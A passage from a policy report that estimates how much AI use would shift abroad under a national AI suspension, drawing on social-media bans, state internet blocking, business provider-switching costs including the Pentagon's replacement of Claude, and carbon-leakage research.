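People saw Snapchat, which is mainly a messaging app, as a substitute for TikTok only if their friends would lose TikTok too. A national ban thus makes the alternatives more attractive because everyone loses access at once.

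The same researchers also studied more than 800 students who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier studies, people who gave up an app individually replaced between 9% and 41% of the time with other social apps. The student study had no control group, so the difference between its result and the earlier ones may have other causes.

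Unlike a new social network, a replacement AI model is useful to the first person who tries it. A programmer can send the same request to a Chinese model without persuading anyone else to switch. Leakage could therefore start faster than the movement away from a social network, even if users chose different replacements. An experiment that withdrew a model from a few hundred people would also be a better guide to a national suspension than a similar experiment with TikTok, because each person's choice depends less on everyone else's.

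The return could also be quicker. RedNote's newcomers had friends and favourite video-makers to go back to on TikTok, since the 14-hour shutdown was too short for those people to leave. AI users have no comparable ties to either the suspended model or its foreign rival, so they could return one at a time if the suspended model came back better or cheaper than the rival. Businesses that had rebuilt their products around the foreign model would find it harder to return.

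### What the bans imply for leakage

Suppose TikTok had been an Indian company when India banned it, and that 20 of every 100 units of its use stopped while the other 80 moved to American and Indian apps in the same proportion as daily videos on Reels and Moj. American apps would gain 56 units and other Indian apps 24. Domestic supply would fall by 76, so the leakage rate would be 56/76, or 74%. If 40 units had stopped instead, the rate would be about 51%. Nobody has measured how much use stopped, and the proportion leaves out YouTube and other Indian apps, so these figures only illustrate how high leakage can be when domestic substitutes are weaker than foreign ones.

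The American case suggests the opposite. RedNote had gained about 3.1 million daily users by 13 January, roughly 3% of TikTok's usual 90 million. If TikTok had been American and, of every 100 units of use, 3 had moved to RedNote, 77 had moved to Instagram and other domestic apps, and 20 had stopped, domestic supply would have fallen by 23 units and the leakage rate would have been 13% (3/23). This resembles a narrow AI order that leaves strong domestic models on sale. An order covering all the leading American models would be more like shutting down TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube together, which would have left RedNote with far less competition.

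After the TikTok ban, Indian users could turn to products from a friendly country. After a suspension of AI systems, Americans looking for models close to the frontier would find mostly Chinese ones. The success of Snack Video suggests that a product's origin would not deter many ordinary users.

A suspension of AI systems would also be harder to enforce. TikTok shut out its own users in both countries, so neither government had to block the app's traffic. A foreign AI company that gained customers from a suspension would have little reason to shut them out.

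## How well states block foreign online services

A government would probably have to block foreign AI providers to keep its residents from using them during a suspension, because those providers would be eager for the extra customers. China, Russia, Iran and Turkey have long blocked foreign services. Their blocks have often cut use by about half, and only a near-total internet shutdown has come close to ending it.

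### Where a state can cut access

A foreign service relies on other companies to reach its users, and a government can give orders to those within its territory.

| Who acts | What they do | Example | Who still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network operators | Filter out traffic to the service | Russia, with equipment at every operator since 2019 | People with a working VPN |
| App stores | Remove the app | DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea, 2025 | People who have the app or use the website |
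| Payment companies | Refuse payments | Russia, for payments to Apple accounts, 2026 | Users of free services |
| Domestic websites | Turn away visitors who use a VPN | More than 20 Russian sites, April 2026 | People who can do without those sites |
| The provider | Refuse to serve the country (geoblocking) | OpenAI and Anthropic in China | People who hide their location |
| Network operators | Cut the whole international connection | Iran, 2026 | People with satellite terminals |

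Geoblocking takes the least effort from the state, but the provider has to cooperate. Filtering works even if the provider refuses, but it gives users a reason to get a VPN, so governments that filter often try to block VPNs too. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors civil liberties, found that 21 of 72 countries had tried to block VPNs or similar tools, according to TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption*.

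### China: small costs and sudden blocks

China's filtering system, known as the Great Firewall, blocks Google, YouTube, Facebook and many foreign news sites. In 2017 the ten most visited websites in China were all domestic, compared with four of the top ten in Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether Chinese students would use the uncensored internet if access were free.

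In November 2015, researchers recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already had a way around the firewall. They gave a random two thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to a tool for bypassing it, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Only 53% of the students who received the tool without further encouragement activated it, despite six rounds of reminders. The researchers also gave 100 students a subscription to a Chinese video service, and 86% activated it within a week, so the students were not simply ignoring the researchers' messages.

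Fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. Some students also received newsletters about foreign news sites, followed by quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers they could find on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading the site after the payments stopped, and about 23% of them later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that the firewall works partly because people who have never used foreign news underestimate its value.

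That conclusion may not extend to AI. The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They had little interest in foreign news but a lot of interest in useful or entertaining services, and an AI model is more like a search engine than a newspaper.

People behave differently when a block takes away something they already use. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts, whose study Chen and Yang cite, collected 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. In this sample, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 afterwards, about 53% of the earlier figure. Those still posting needed a VPN or a similar tool. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone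 downloads in China. New Twitter accounts tagged to the mainland also increased more than sixfold that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. People who had found a way back to Instagram could also reach every other blocked site.

The 53% figure probably overstates how many ordinary users stayed. It covers people who posted and shared their location, and users with the most likes and comments were the most likely to stay.

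Together the two studies suggest that people are more likely to get round a block on a foreign AI model if they have already relied on it for a month than if they have never used it. A government planning to block foreign models during a suspension would therefore do better to start on the first day. But people who had just lost their usual domestic model would want a replacement more than the Beijing students wanted foreign news. Chinese users also had domestic search engines and social networks to fall back on, while a wide suspension order would remove the domestic AI equivalents.

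### Russia: from a failed block to a partial one

Russia's first attempt to block a very popular service failed. In April 2018 the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram by cutting off millions of internet addresses, many of them belonging to Amazon and Google. This disrupted unrelated shops and services while Telegram kept working for most people, and the government gave up in June 2020.

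Russia began to build a better blocking system with a law that took effect in November 2019. The law required every telecoms operator to install equipment through which Roskomnadzor could filter traffic itself (Meduza, *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet*, 2026). After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and from 2024 it slowed YouTube.

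Millions of people learned to use VPNs because of these blocks. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, argues that few people had cared enough to get round the earlier blocks, but many wanted Instagram. She notes that Instagram and YouTube are still among the most popular sites in Russia. The regulator at first blocked VPNs one at a time, and users moved to others that still worked. According to CEPA, the regulator adopted more sophisticated methods only after 2024.

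The Russian government began restricting WhatsApp in stages in late 2025 and turned to Telegram in earnest in February 2026. Slowing Telegram had little effect at first. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the number of users fell by about 1.5% in the first quarter. In early April the success rate of attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN dropped to 5%, and daily use then fell sharply. The table uses figures from Antipov (2026), *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*. The January numbers are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

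| Daily users in Russia | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | about 79 million | 40.2 million | −49% |
| WhatsApp | about 45 million | 25.6 million | −43% |
| Max (Russian, state-backed) | about 50 million | 68.6 million | +37% |

Monthly figures show a different pattern. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports that between September 2025 and September 2026 WhatsApp's monthly users on Android phones fell by 30%, to 57.9 million, while Telegram's rose by 26%, to 114 million. The Telegram figure is surprisingly high for a country of about 145 million people, many of whom own iPhones, so it may count some people twice. The two sets of figures also come from different companies and cover different months. Both could still be roughly right if many people now open Telegram occasionally rather than every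 day.

A July survey by the pollster Levada, *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026), supports the view that regular use fell. It found that the share of Russians who got news from Telegram channels had halved since the block. For AI, daily use is the better measure, because someone who opens a foreign model once a month moves little work abroad.

Some Russians moved to foreign apps that the government had not blocked. According to OSW, the combined number using Turkey's BiP, South Korea's KakaoTalk and China's WeChat rose by 60% in March, to about 3.3 million. A government that blocks services by name has to keep adding to its list, as with the Chinese apps banned in India.

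### Counting VPN users

The number of Russians with a VPN is uncertain. *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Russians downloaded the five most popular VPN apps from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier. But downloads can exceed users because people often install several apps in case one stops working. Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026) gives 35.7 million downloads over a year, while the five leading apps had only 7.3 million active users at the end of 2025.

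Estimates of how many people use VPNs are more useful. The Moscow Times' *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (2026) cites an estimate that 37.6% of Russian internet users rely on VPNs, and a 2025 survey in which 46% of respondents had used one at least once. OSW puts the share at 40% or more. In an April 2026 survey that Kolomychenko cites, more than half of people aged 18 to 45 admitted to using a VPN. The true figure may be higher, since some people will not admit it to a pollster.

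Roskomnadzor aims to block 92% of VPN traffic by 2030, and the government has budgeted a record 60 billion rubles for filtering over the next three years. The government is also making VPNs inconvenient to use. Banks, large retailers and government sites now block visitors who use one, and the digital ministry wants mobile operators to charge VPN users more. Long-blocked services can still recover. Antipov (2026) reports in *Заблокированные, но живее всех живых* that Instagram and Discord were growing faster in Russia by July than the newly restricted Telegram and WhatsApp.

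The restrictions have hurt Russian businesses. In a survey by the country's main industrial lobby, 85% of companies called the effects on their work "critical" or "significant", according to OSW. Traffic to the online retailer Wildberries fell by 10% around the time it began refusing VPN users. Some of the damage comes from mobile internet shutdowns, which the security services justify as a defence against drones. A government that blocked only AI services would avoid that part of the damage.

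### Iran: filtering and full shutdowns

Iran followed a similar path earlier, blocking Telegram in 2018 and Instagram and WhatsApp in 2022. According to Re:Russia, a site that analyses Russian politics, each extension of the blocks in both countries drives more people to VPNs.

In 2026 Iran went much further and shut down nearly all internet access twice, for 20 days during protests in January and for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February, according to Freedom House's annual survey, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026). The second shutdown is the longest nationwide one in the survey's 16 years. Internet traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level for most of that time, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). A VPN cannot reach foreign services without an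 international connection.

Even then the state did not control all internet access, because some Iranians had terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The government jammed the service and tried to confiscate the terminals. In September a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut off the electricity to keep people offline in a crisis (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*).

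A shutdown also stops exports, online shops and programmers' work. If 5% of a country's output depends on the international internet, losing all of that for 88 days would cost about 1.2% of a year's output. By May, Iranian companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages, which restored the connection at five times the usual price for customers who agreed to surveillance. No plausible AI suspension would justify such measures, but a state may need measures this drastic to stop nearly all use.

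Iran's ordinary filtering has also become stricter. In *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, Habibinia (2026) reports users' complaints in June that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN. These are individual accounts rather than measurements, but they suggest that VPNs do not always get around the filtering.

### Turkey: blocks under court review

Turkey blocked all of Wikipedia from April 2017 to January 2020 because of articles that linked the state to jihadist groups in Syria. Wikipedia encrypts its connections, so network operators could not block only those articles. The block ended after the constitutional court ruled that it violated freedom of expression, but the case took more than two and a half years. A court that slow would be little help to a foreign AI company during a suspension of a few months.

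Turkey also uses throttling, which makes a service too slow to use without formally blocking it. It restricted Twitter for several hours after the February 2023 earthquakes, while people were using the site to call for rescue. In March 2025, it slowed several social networks for about two days after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor.

In July 2025 Turkey became one of the first countries to block the output of an AI model. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had insulted President Erdoğan in replies to users, and a court in Ankara ordered the content blocked. The authorities targeted about 50 posts, and Grok itself remained available. Such an order can remove answers a chatbot has published but can't affect what it tells people in private.

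### Blocks on AI services

China is the clearest test of blocking AI, because both the Chinese government and American companies restrict access to American models. The Great Firewall blocks ChatGPT, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in the country. In July 2024 OpenAI cut off Chinese developers who had been sending requests directly to its models. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered those developers free tokens and help with switching. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms.

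Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic was campaigning for tighter controls on China at the time. If its figures are right, well-funded organisations can get through two barriers at once, but the figures don't measure how many ordinary Chinese users do the same.

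Democracies have used gentler measures against DeepSeek. When Italy's data-protection authority asked the company in January 2025 how it handled personal data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that month, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. South Korea halted new downloads from mid-February to late April 2025, until DeepSeek changed its privacy practices, but left the website and existing apps working. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices.

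Italy and South Korea mainly made it harder for new users to start using the service. The Beijing experiment suggests that even a small obstacle like this can deter many people, especially when they can easily use ChatGPT instead. It would deter fewer if the American alternatives were offline too.

### What a half-effective block does to leakage

After they were blocked, Instagram in China kept about 53% of its daily posters, and Telegram and WhatsApp in Russia kept 51% and 57% of their daily users. These figures are similar partly by luck, since the services and counting methods differ, but half is a reasonable starting estimate for the share of users kept by a popular service that people already use when it is blocked.

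The earlier example assumed that border measures completely blocked access to foreign services. The table shows what happens if half of the home users keep using those services. As before, half of those who lose access switch to foreign open-weight models on rented domestic computers.

| Leakage rate, invented figures | Block works perfectly | Half of home users get through |
|---|---|---|
| No border measures | 70% | 70% |
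| Foreign services barred | 55% | 62.5% |
| Cloud hosting barred too | 25% | 39% |

A half-effective block on services achieves little by itself, because many of the people it stops turn to hosted open-weight models. Combining it with a block on those hosted models cuts leakage by almost half. That figure is a little optimistic because it leaves out people who return to a blocked service after losing a hosted model.

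Businesses would probably comply with a block more often than individuals. A company needs a reliable connection, a contract and an invoice it can show to an auditor, and it has more to lose from breaking the law. The figures from China and Russia don't separate business use from individual use, but if companies account for most AI use, a block could stop more than half of it.

### The cost in a democracy

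People in democracies also get round restrictions they dislike. Downloads of Proton VPN rose by 1,800% on the weekend the United Kingdom began requiring age checks on websites with pornographic or violent content, according to CEPA's *Blocked and Bypassed Russians Evade Internet Censorship*. There is better evidence from Australia, which banned social media accounts for children under 16. Vesteinsson reports that companies had removed about five million accounts by March 2026, yet in one early survey 85% of under-16s said they still used social media.

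A democracy that tried to close these gaps would have to copy some of Russia's methods. Utah took a step in that direction in March 2026 with a law that requires pornographic websites to work out whether visitors from the state are using a VPN. Vesteinsson warns that websites may come to treat all encrypted traffic as suspect. VPNs protect journalists, travellers and companies' internal networks, so a campaign against VPNs would harm many people who have no interest in foreign AI.

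Governments also find it hard to give up filtering equipment once they have it. A system installed to block AI models for 60 days could later block newspapers, and courts may take years to intervene, as the Turkish case shows. Blocking can do a government serious political damage even without free elections. Putin's approval rating in a state poll fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April 2026, and The Straits Times lists the internet restrictions among the likely reasons, alongside rising prices, tax increases and war fatigue.

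A democratic government would get more for its effort from orders to app stores, payment companies and business customers, perhaps backed by a court-approved block on a few named services. Some people would still reach the services. That may be tolerable if the aim is to stop a large shift of ordinary work abroad, but these measures would do much less against a small number of determined criminals.

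### Models that need no connection

All these methods target the connection between a user and a remote service, which a downloaded model doesn't need. When Italy acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the company had already published the weights of its R1 model. Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services within days, so businesses could use it without sending any data to China. That removed much of the privacy problem, but hosting a model elsewhere would not remove the danger if a state had suspended it because the model itself was unsafe.

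Besides restricting hosting and business use, a government could block the sites that distribute the weights, as China has done with Hugging Face since 2023. This would make new downloads harder, particularly for people without technical skills, but anyone who already had a copy could pass it on by disk.

To find private copies of a model, officials would have to search people's computers or require software that reports what runs on them. Even Iran's internet shutdown could not have stopped people from using these copies, because a model on a laptop works just as well offline.

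## How hard it is for businesses to change AI provider

An individual can start using a foreign chatbot in a minute, but a business that has built a product on a suspended model has to rebuild part of that product before it can switch. If companies account for most AI use, the shift to foreign providers can grow only as fast as they can switch. A small company might need a week or two, and a large regulated one several months.

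### Moving a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop and an insurer each run an AI customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up customers' records and makes small payments. The government suspends the model behind both agents, and both companies choose a foreign replacement.

| Step (invented times) | Online shop | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of the new provider | None | 10 weeks |
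| Contract and data location | Minutes, on standard terms | 8 weeks, during the review |
| Change the interface call | Under an hour | 1 day |
| Rewrite the prompts | 2 days | 2 weeks |
| Reconnect the tools | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| Rebuild the fine-tuned version | Not needed | 3 weeks |
| Retest on past conversations | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| Total | 6 working days | About 21 weeks |

The interface call is the line of code that sends a request to the provider. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer may only have to change a web address, an access key and the model's name. The tools are the company's own systems that the model uses, such as the one that issues refunds. The programmer has to check that the new model uses each of them correctly.

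Fine-tuning is further training on a company's own examples. The provider of a closed model keeps the resulting weights, so the insurer has to repeat the training on the new model. The insurer also can't send real customer records to a provider it hasn't approved, so most of its technical work can't start until the review is finished.

### Prompts and retesting

Prompts, the written instructions given to a model, can work less well on another model. *The language of prompting* (2023) found many cases in which the best prompt for one model lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on another. Newer research finds smaller and less predictable effects. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy on a reasoning test by an average of 1.4 points. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed prompts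 improved performance on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened it in 16. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models too, but one failed on all of them.

Moving to a much smaller model is riskier. In *PMPO* (2025), a small DeepSeek model answered 77% of navigation questions correctly with a prompt tuned for it, but 58% with one tuned for a much larger Qwen model. *PMPO* concludes that prompts consistently work best on the model they were tuned for, but in its results a Llama model scored 80% with its own prompt and 86% with the large Qwen model's.

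Small differences between models can matter when an agent handles money. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents kept to their rules after being put under pressure in a test. Agents running on Google's Gemma complied 97.1% of the time and those on GLM 93.8%. At those rates, a company moving from Gemma to GLM would see its agents break their rules in 6.2% of cases instead of 2.9%. An insurer would want to test for this before customers were affected.

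### Businesses with several suppliers

Many large companies already use more than one model. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said their companies used at least five. Switching suppliers is less common. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that 11% of the companies it surveyed had switched in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Both firms invest in AI companies, and their samples are not representative of all businesses.

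There is better evidence about switching in cloud computing, where a 2025 inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. Changing only the AI model should be easier, because the company's data and other software can stay where they are.

A second supplier helps during an industry-wide suspension only if the order doesn't cover it. A bank that uses both Claude and ChatGPT is well protected if one company fails, but a suspension order could cut off both on the same day. A company that already sends some work to a Chinese model could send more work to that model.

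### Contracts and the EU Data Act

A business can sign with a new provider before its old contract ends. But if it promised to spend a minimum amount with the old provider, it may have to keep paying, unless the contract excuses it from paying when a government stops the service.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. A provider may require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

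The act probably covers many AI services sold through the cloud, but it would do little to speed up a move during a suspension. Customers can take their own data but not the provider's trade secrets, which probably include the weights of a fine-tuned closed model. The act also can't shorten the insurer's security review or retesting. Two months' notice and a 30-day transfer would take longer than a short suspension.

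### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US government forced its own agencies and contractors to change AI provider in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products within six months (Mayer Brown, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

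Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Anthropic replied that the law covered only work on defence contracts. The department later narrowed the ban to that work.

Civilian agencies began moving off Claude within days. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the State, Treasury and Health departments told staff on 2 March to stop using it. About 100 Treasury engineers had used Claude for programming, and a spokesman told FedScoop that their migration "proceeded easily". The State Department gave employees who had built their own assistants on Claude until 6 March to move them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship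 StateChat* (2026). The quick switch left the department's chatbot on GPT-4.1, which The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls outdated.

The military needed about seven months to replace Claude. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, whose software gave the military access to Claude, said that swapping the models was simple, but that removing Claude from each connected system, getting security approval for the replacement and retraining staff were slow. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office could take months. She also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would miss the different mistakes of a new model.

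The department's first memo, dated 6 March, set a 180-day deadline and allowed exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). A second memo restarted the 180 days on 2 April, moving the deadline to 29 September. By June the department had finished about two thirds of the work, according to remarks by its technology chief, Emil Michael, quoted by MeriTalk. On 10 September he put the figure for classified systems at about 90% (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that use had ended. BBC sources said Claude was still analysing data the week before, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё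 ещё на посту* (2026).

On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to list every use of Claude by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that a contractor may not know which of its programs depend on Claude, because software companies build on one another's products. After a suspension order, many businesses would discover such dependencies only when a program stopped working.

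McNamee reports that some defence technology companies dropped Claude at once, while the military kept using it in its campaign against Iran until a replacement was ready. In a suspension, businesses would lose their old model on the first day and have to manage without it, or with a weaker one, until the new one was ready.

### The court cases

Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views. She also struck down orders by eight other agencies to stop using Claude, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

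The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

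Most of the migration was over before the August ruling, so winning in court did little to bring the Pentagon back as a customer. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had "no operational impact" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but Palantir's business benefits from the idea that models are easy to exchange.

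All of these replacements were American. A business that lost every leading American model would have to do the same technical work and also deal with any legal obstacles to using a foreign supplier.

### Obstacles to a foreign provider

Procurement bans are the strongest obstacle to switching. Federal civilian agencies can't buy DeepSeek's products, and a contractor that serves both the government and private customers may avoid Chinese models altogether rather than maintain two sets of systems.

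Data-protection law affects many more companies. The EU has not recognised China's privacy protection as adequate, so a European company that sends personal data to a Chinese provider needs contractual safeguards and must judge whether they would work in practice. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted supplier contracts that would give Chinese companies access to large collections of sensitive data, such as health or financial records on more than 10,000 Americans.

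Liability also discourages businesses from switching to a foreign provider. If a foreign model gives a customer harmful advice, the insurer may have to pay compensation and then try to recover the money from a company with no domestic assets. Business customers may also object to having their data sent abroad, or have contracts that forbid it.

Running a foreign open-weight model on a domestic company's servers avoids several of these problems. The data can stay in the country, and the insurer can use a supplier it can sue in domestic courts. If the insurer already rents computers from that supplier, it may be able to skip most of the 10-week security review and the new contract. That would cut its move from about 21 weeks to 11, plus any time spent checking the model itself. A ban on models by country of origin would still apply, and the insurer would still be responsible for what its agent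 tells customers. Some customers may object to a Chinese model wherever it runs.

### Who would move first

A business that expects service to return has to decide whether moving is worth the trouble. If it has no other use for the new model, it gains from moving only when the suspension lasts longer than:

break-even length = time needed to move + (cost of moving ÷ monthly value of the service)

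Suppose the shop pays one engineer $800 a day for six working days, or $4,800, and its agent saves $10,000 a month. Suppose also that the insurer pays four engineers $4,000 a week each for 11 weeks, or $176,000, and its agent saves $60,000 a month.

| Invented example | Time needed to move | Break-even length of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Individual developer | Minutes | Almost any |
| Online shop | 8 days | About 3 weeks |
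| Insurer, open-weight model on its existing cloud | 11 weeks | About 5½ months |
| Insurer, new foreign provider | 21 weeks | Nearly 8 months |

Individual developers would therefore probably move first, then small companies, then regulated ones. In a 30-day suspension, the insurer would do better to have staff answer its customers than to change provider. Developers may also stay with domestic providers if a good domestic model remains on sale, as in June 2026. In a six-month suspension, the insurer would have reason to move to an open-weight model on its existing cloud, and many small companies would have been using foreign models for months.

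Preparing in advance could change which businesses switch first. EU rules already require banks and insurers to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. An insurer that had tested a foreign open-weight model as part of its plan could switch to it in days. Businesses also have to guess how long a suspension will last. More of them would start to switch if the government had already extended the suspension twice than if it had set a firm end date.

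## What carbon leakage and border charges show

No government has suspended its whole AI industry, so nobody has measured how much leakage such an order would cause. The best-measured parallel is climate policy, where some countries make pollution expensive and others don't. Economists have estimated how much pollution moves abroad as a result and how much a charge on imports reduces that shift. The EU's charge took full effect in January 2026.

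### How carbon leaks

The EU and many other governments run emissions trading systems, in which a company needs an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies can trade allowances, which gives emissions a price. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of these systems and describes several ways the systems can raise emissions elsewhere.

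A steelworks that pays for its carbon has to charge more or earn less, so customers may switch to a foreign mill that doesn't pay. Over time, the steel company may build its next plant abroad. When one region burns less coal and gas, the world price falls and other regions burn more. But foreign companies may also copy cleaner technology and emit less.

An AI suspension could affect chip prices much as climate policy affects fuel prices. If the suspended companies rented fewer chips, foreign providers might pay less to rent them.

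Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, give the usual formula, which has the same form as the one for AI use:

carbon leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the countries with the policy ÷ fall in emissions inside them

At a leakage rate of 12%, a cut of 100 tonnes at home still lowers world emissions by 88 tonnes. If the rate is above 100%, the policy increases world emissions.

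### What models predict

Most predictions come from computer models of the world economy. Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri (2012), in *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, compared several models using the same data and the same policy, in which a group of developed countries cut world emissions by 10%. They then added a border adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods and refunds exporters' carbon costs. Branger and Quirion combined 310 estimates from 25 studies. Many of those studies came from the same modelling project as the 2012 comparison, so the two sets of results are not independent.

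| Predicted leakage rate | Without border adjustment | With border adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri | 5% to 19%, mean 12% | 2% to 12%, mean 8% |
| Branger and Quirion | Usually 5% to 25%, mean 14% | Usually −5% to 15%, mean 6% |

A negative rate means emissions fall abroad as well. Branger and Quirion found that border adjustment lowers the leakage rate by 6 percentage points when other assumptions are held constant. Some leakage remains, partly because a charge on traded goods doesn't stop fuel from becoming cheaper abroad.

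The more recent review by Chen and colleagues found a wider range of predictions, from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Some of the studies it covers look only at the energy sector or a few polluting industries, which may explain the higher figures. *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited* (Böhringer, Dube and colleagues, 2026) attributes differences between predictions to the design of the charge, how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices, and the trade data in the model.

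Leakage falls as more countries take part. Chen and colleagues estimate that covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. One study they cite predicts that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Most close substitutes for American AI models are Chinese, so if China joined a suspension, that might likewise reduce leakage more than a border measure could.

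### What researchers have observed

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for 37 industrialized countries but none for China or India. Most models predicted leakage of 5% to 40%, and one predicted 130%. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) examined the carbon emitted to make goods traded among 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. It found that having targets increased the carbon countries imported from those without targets by about 8%, and made those imports about 3% more carbon-intensive.

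The 8% is a rise in imports, not a leakage rate. If a country cuts its own emissions by 100 tonnes and producing its normal imports emits 200 tonnes, an 8% rise in imports adds 16 tonnes abroad, a leakage rate of 16%. If producing its normal imports emits 50 tonnes, the rate is 4%.

Studies of the EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, have mostly found little leakage. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage in trade. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined companies' reported emissions by region from 2007 to 2014 and found no significant shift out of Europe. But *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Wang and Kuusi, 2024) found some leakage in newer data.

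The evidence on investment is less reassuring. Chen and colleagues found that emissions trading systems led companies to invest more in places without them. In China, this happened within about three years of the start of regional trials, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. These studies use measures such as the number of new subsidiaries, so they don't give a leakage rate. They suggest that AI companies might plan new sites abroad if they expected repeated suspensions, even if each one cost them little.

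### Why observed leakage may be low

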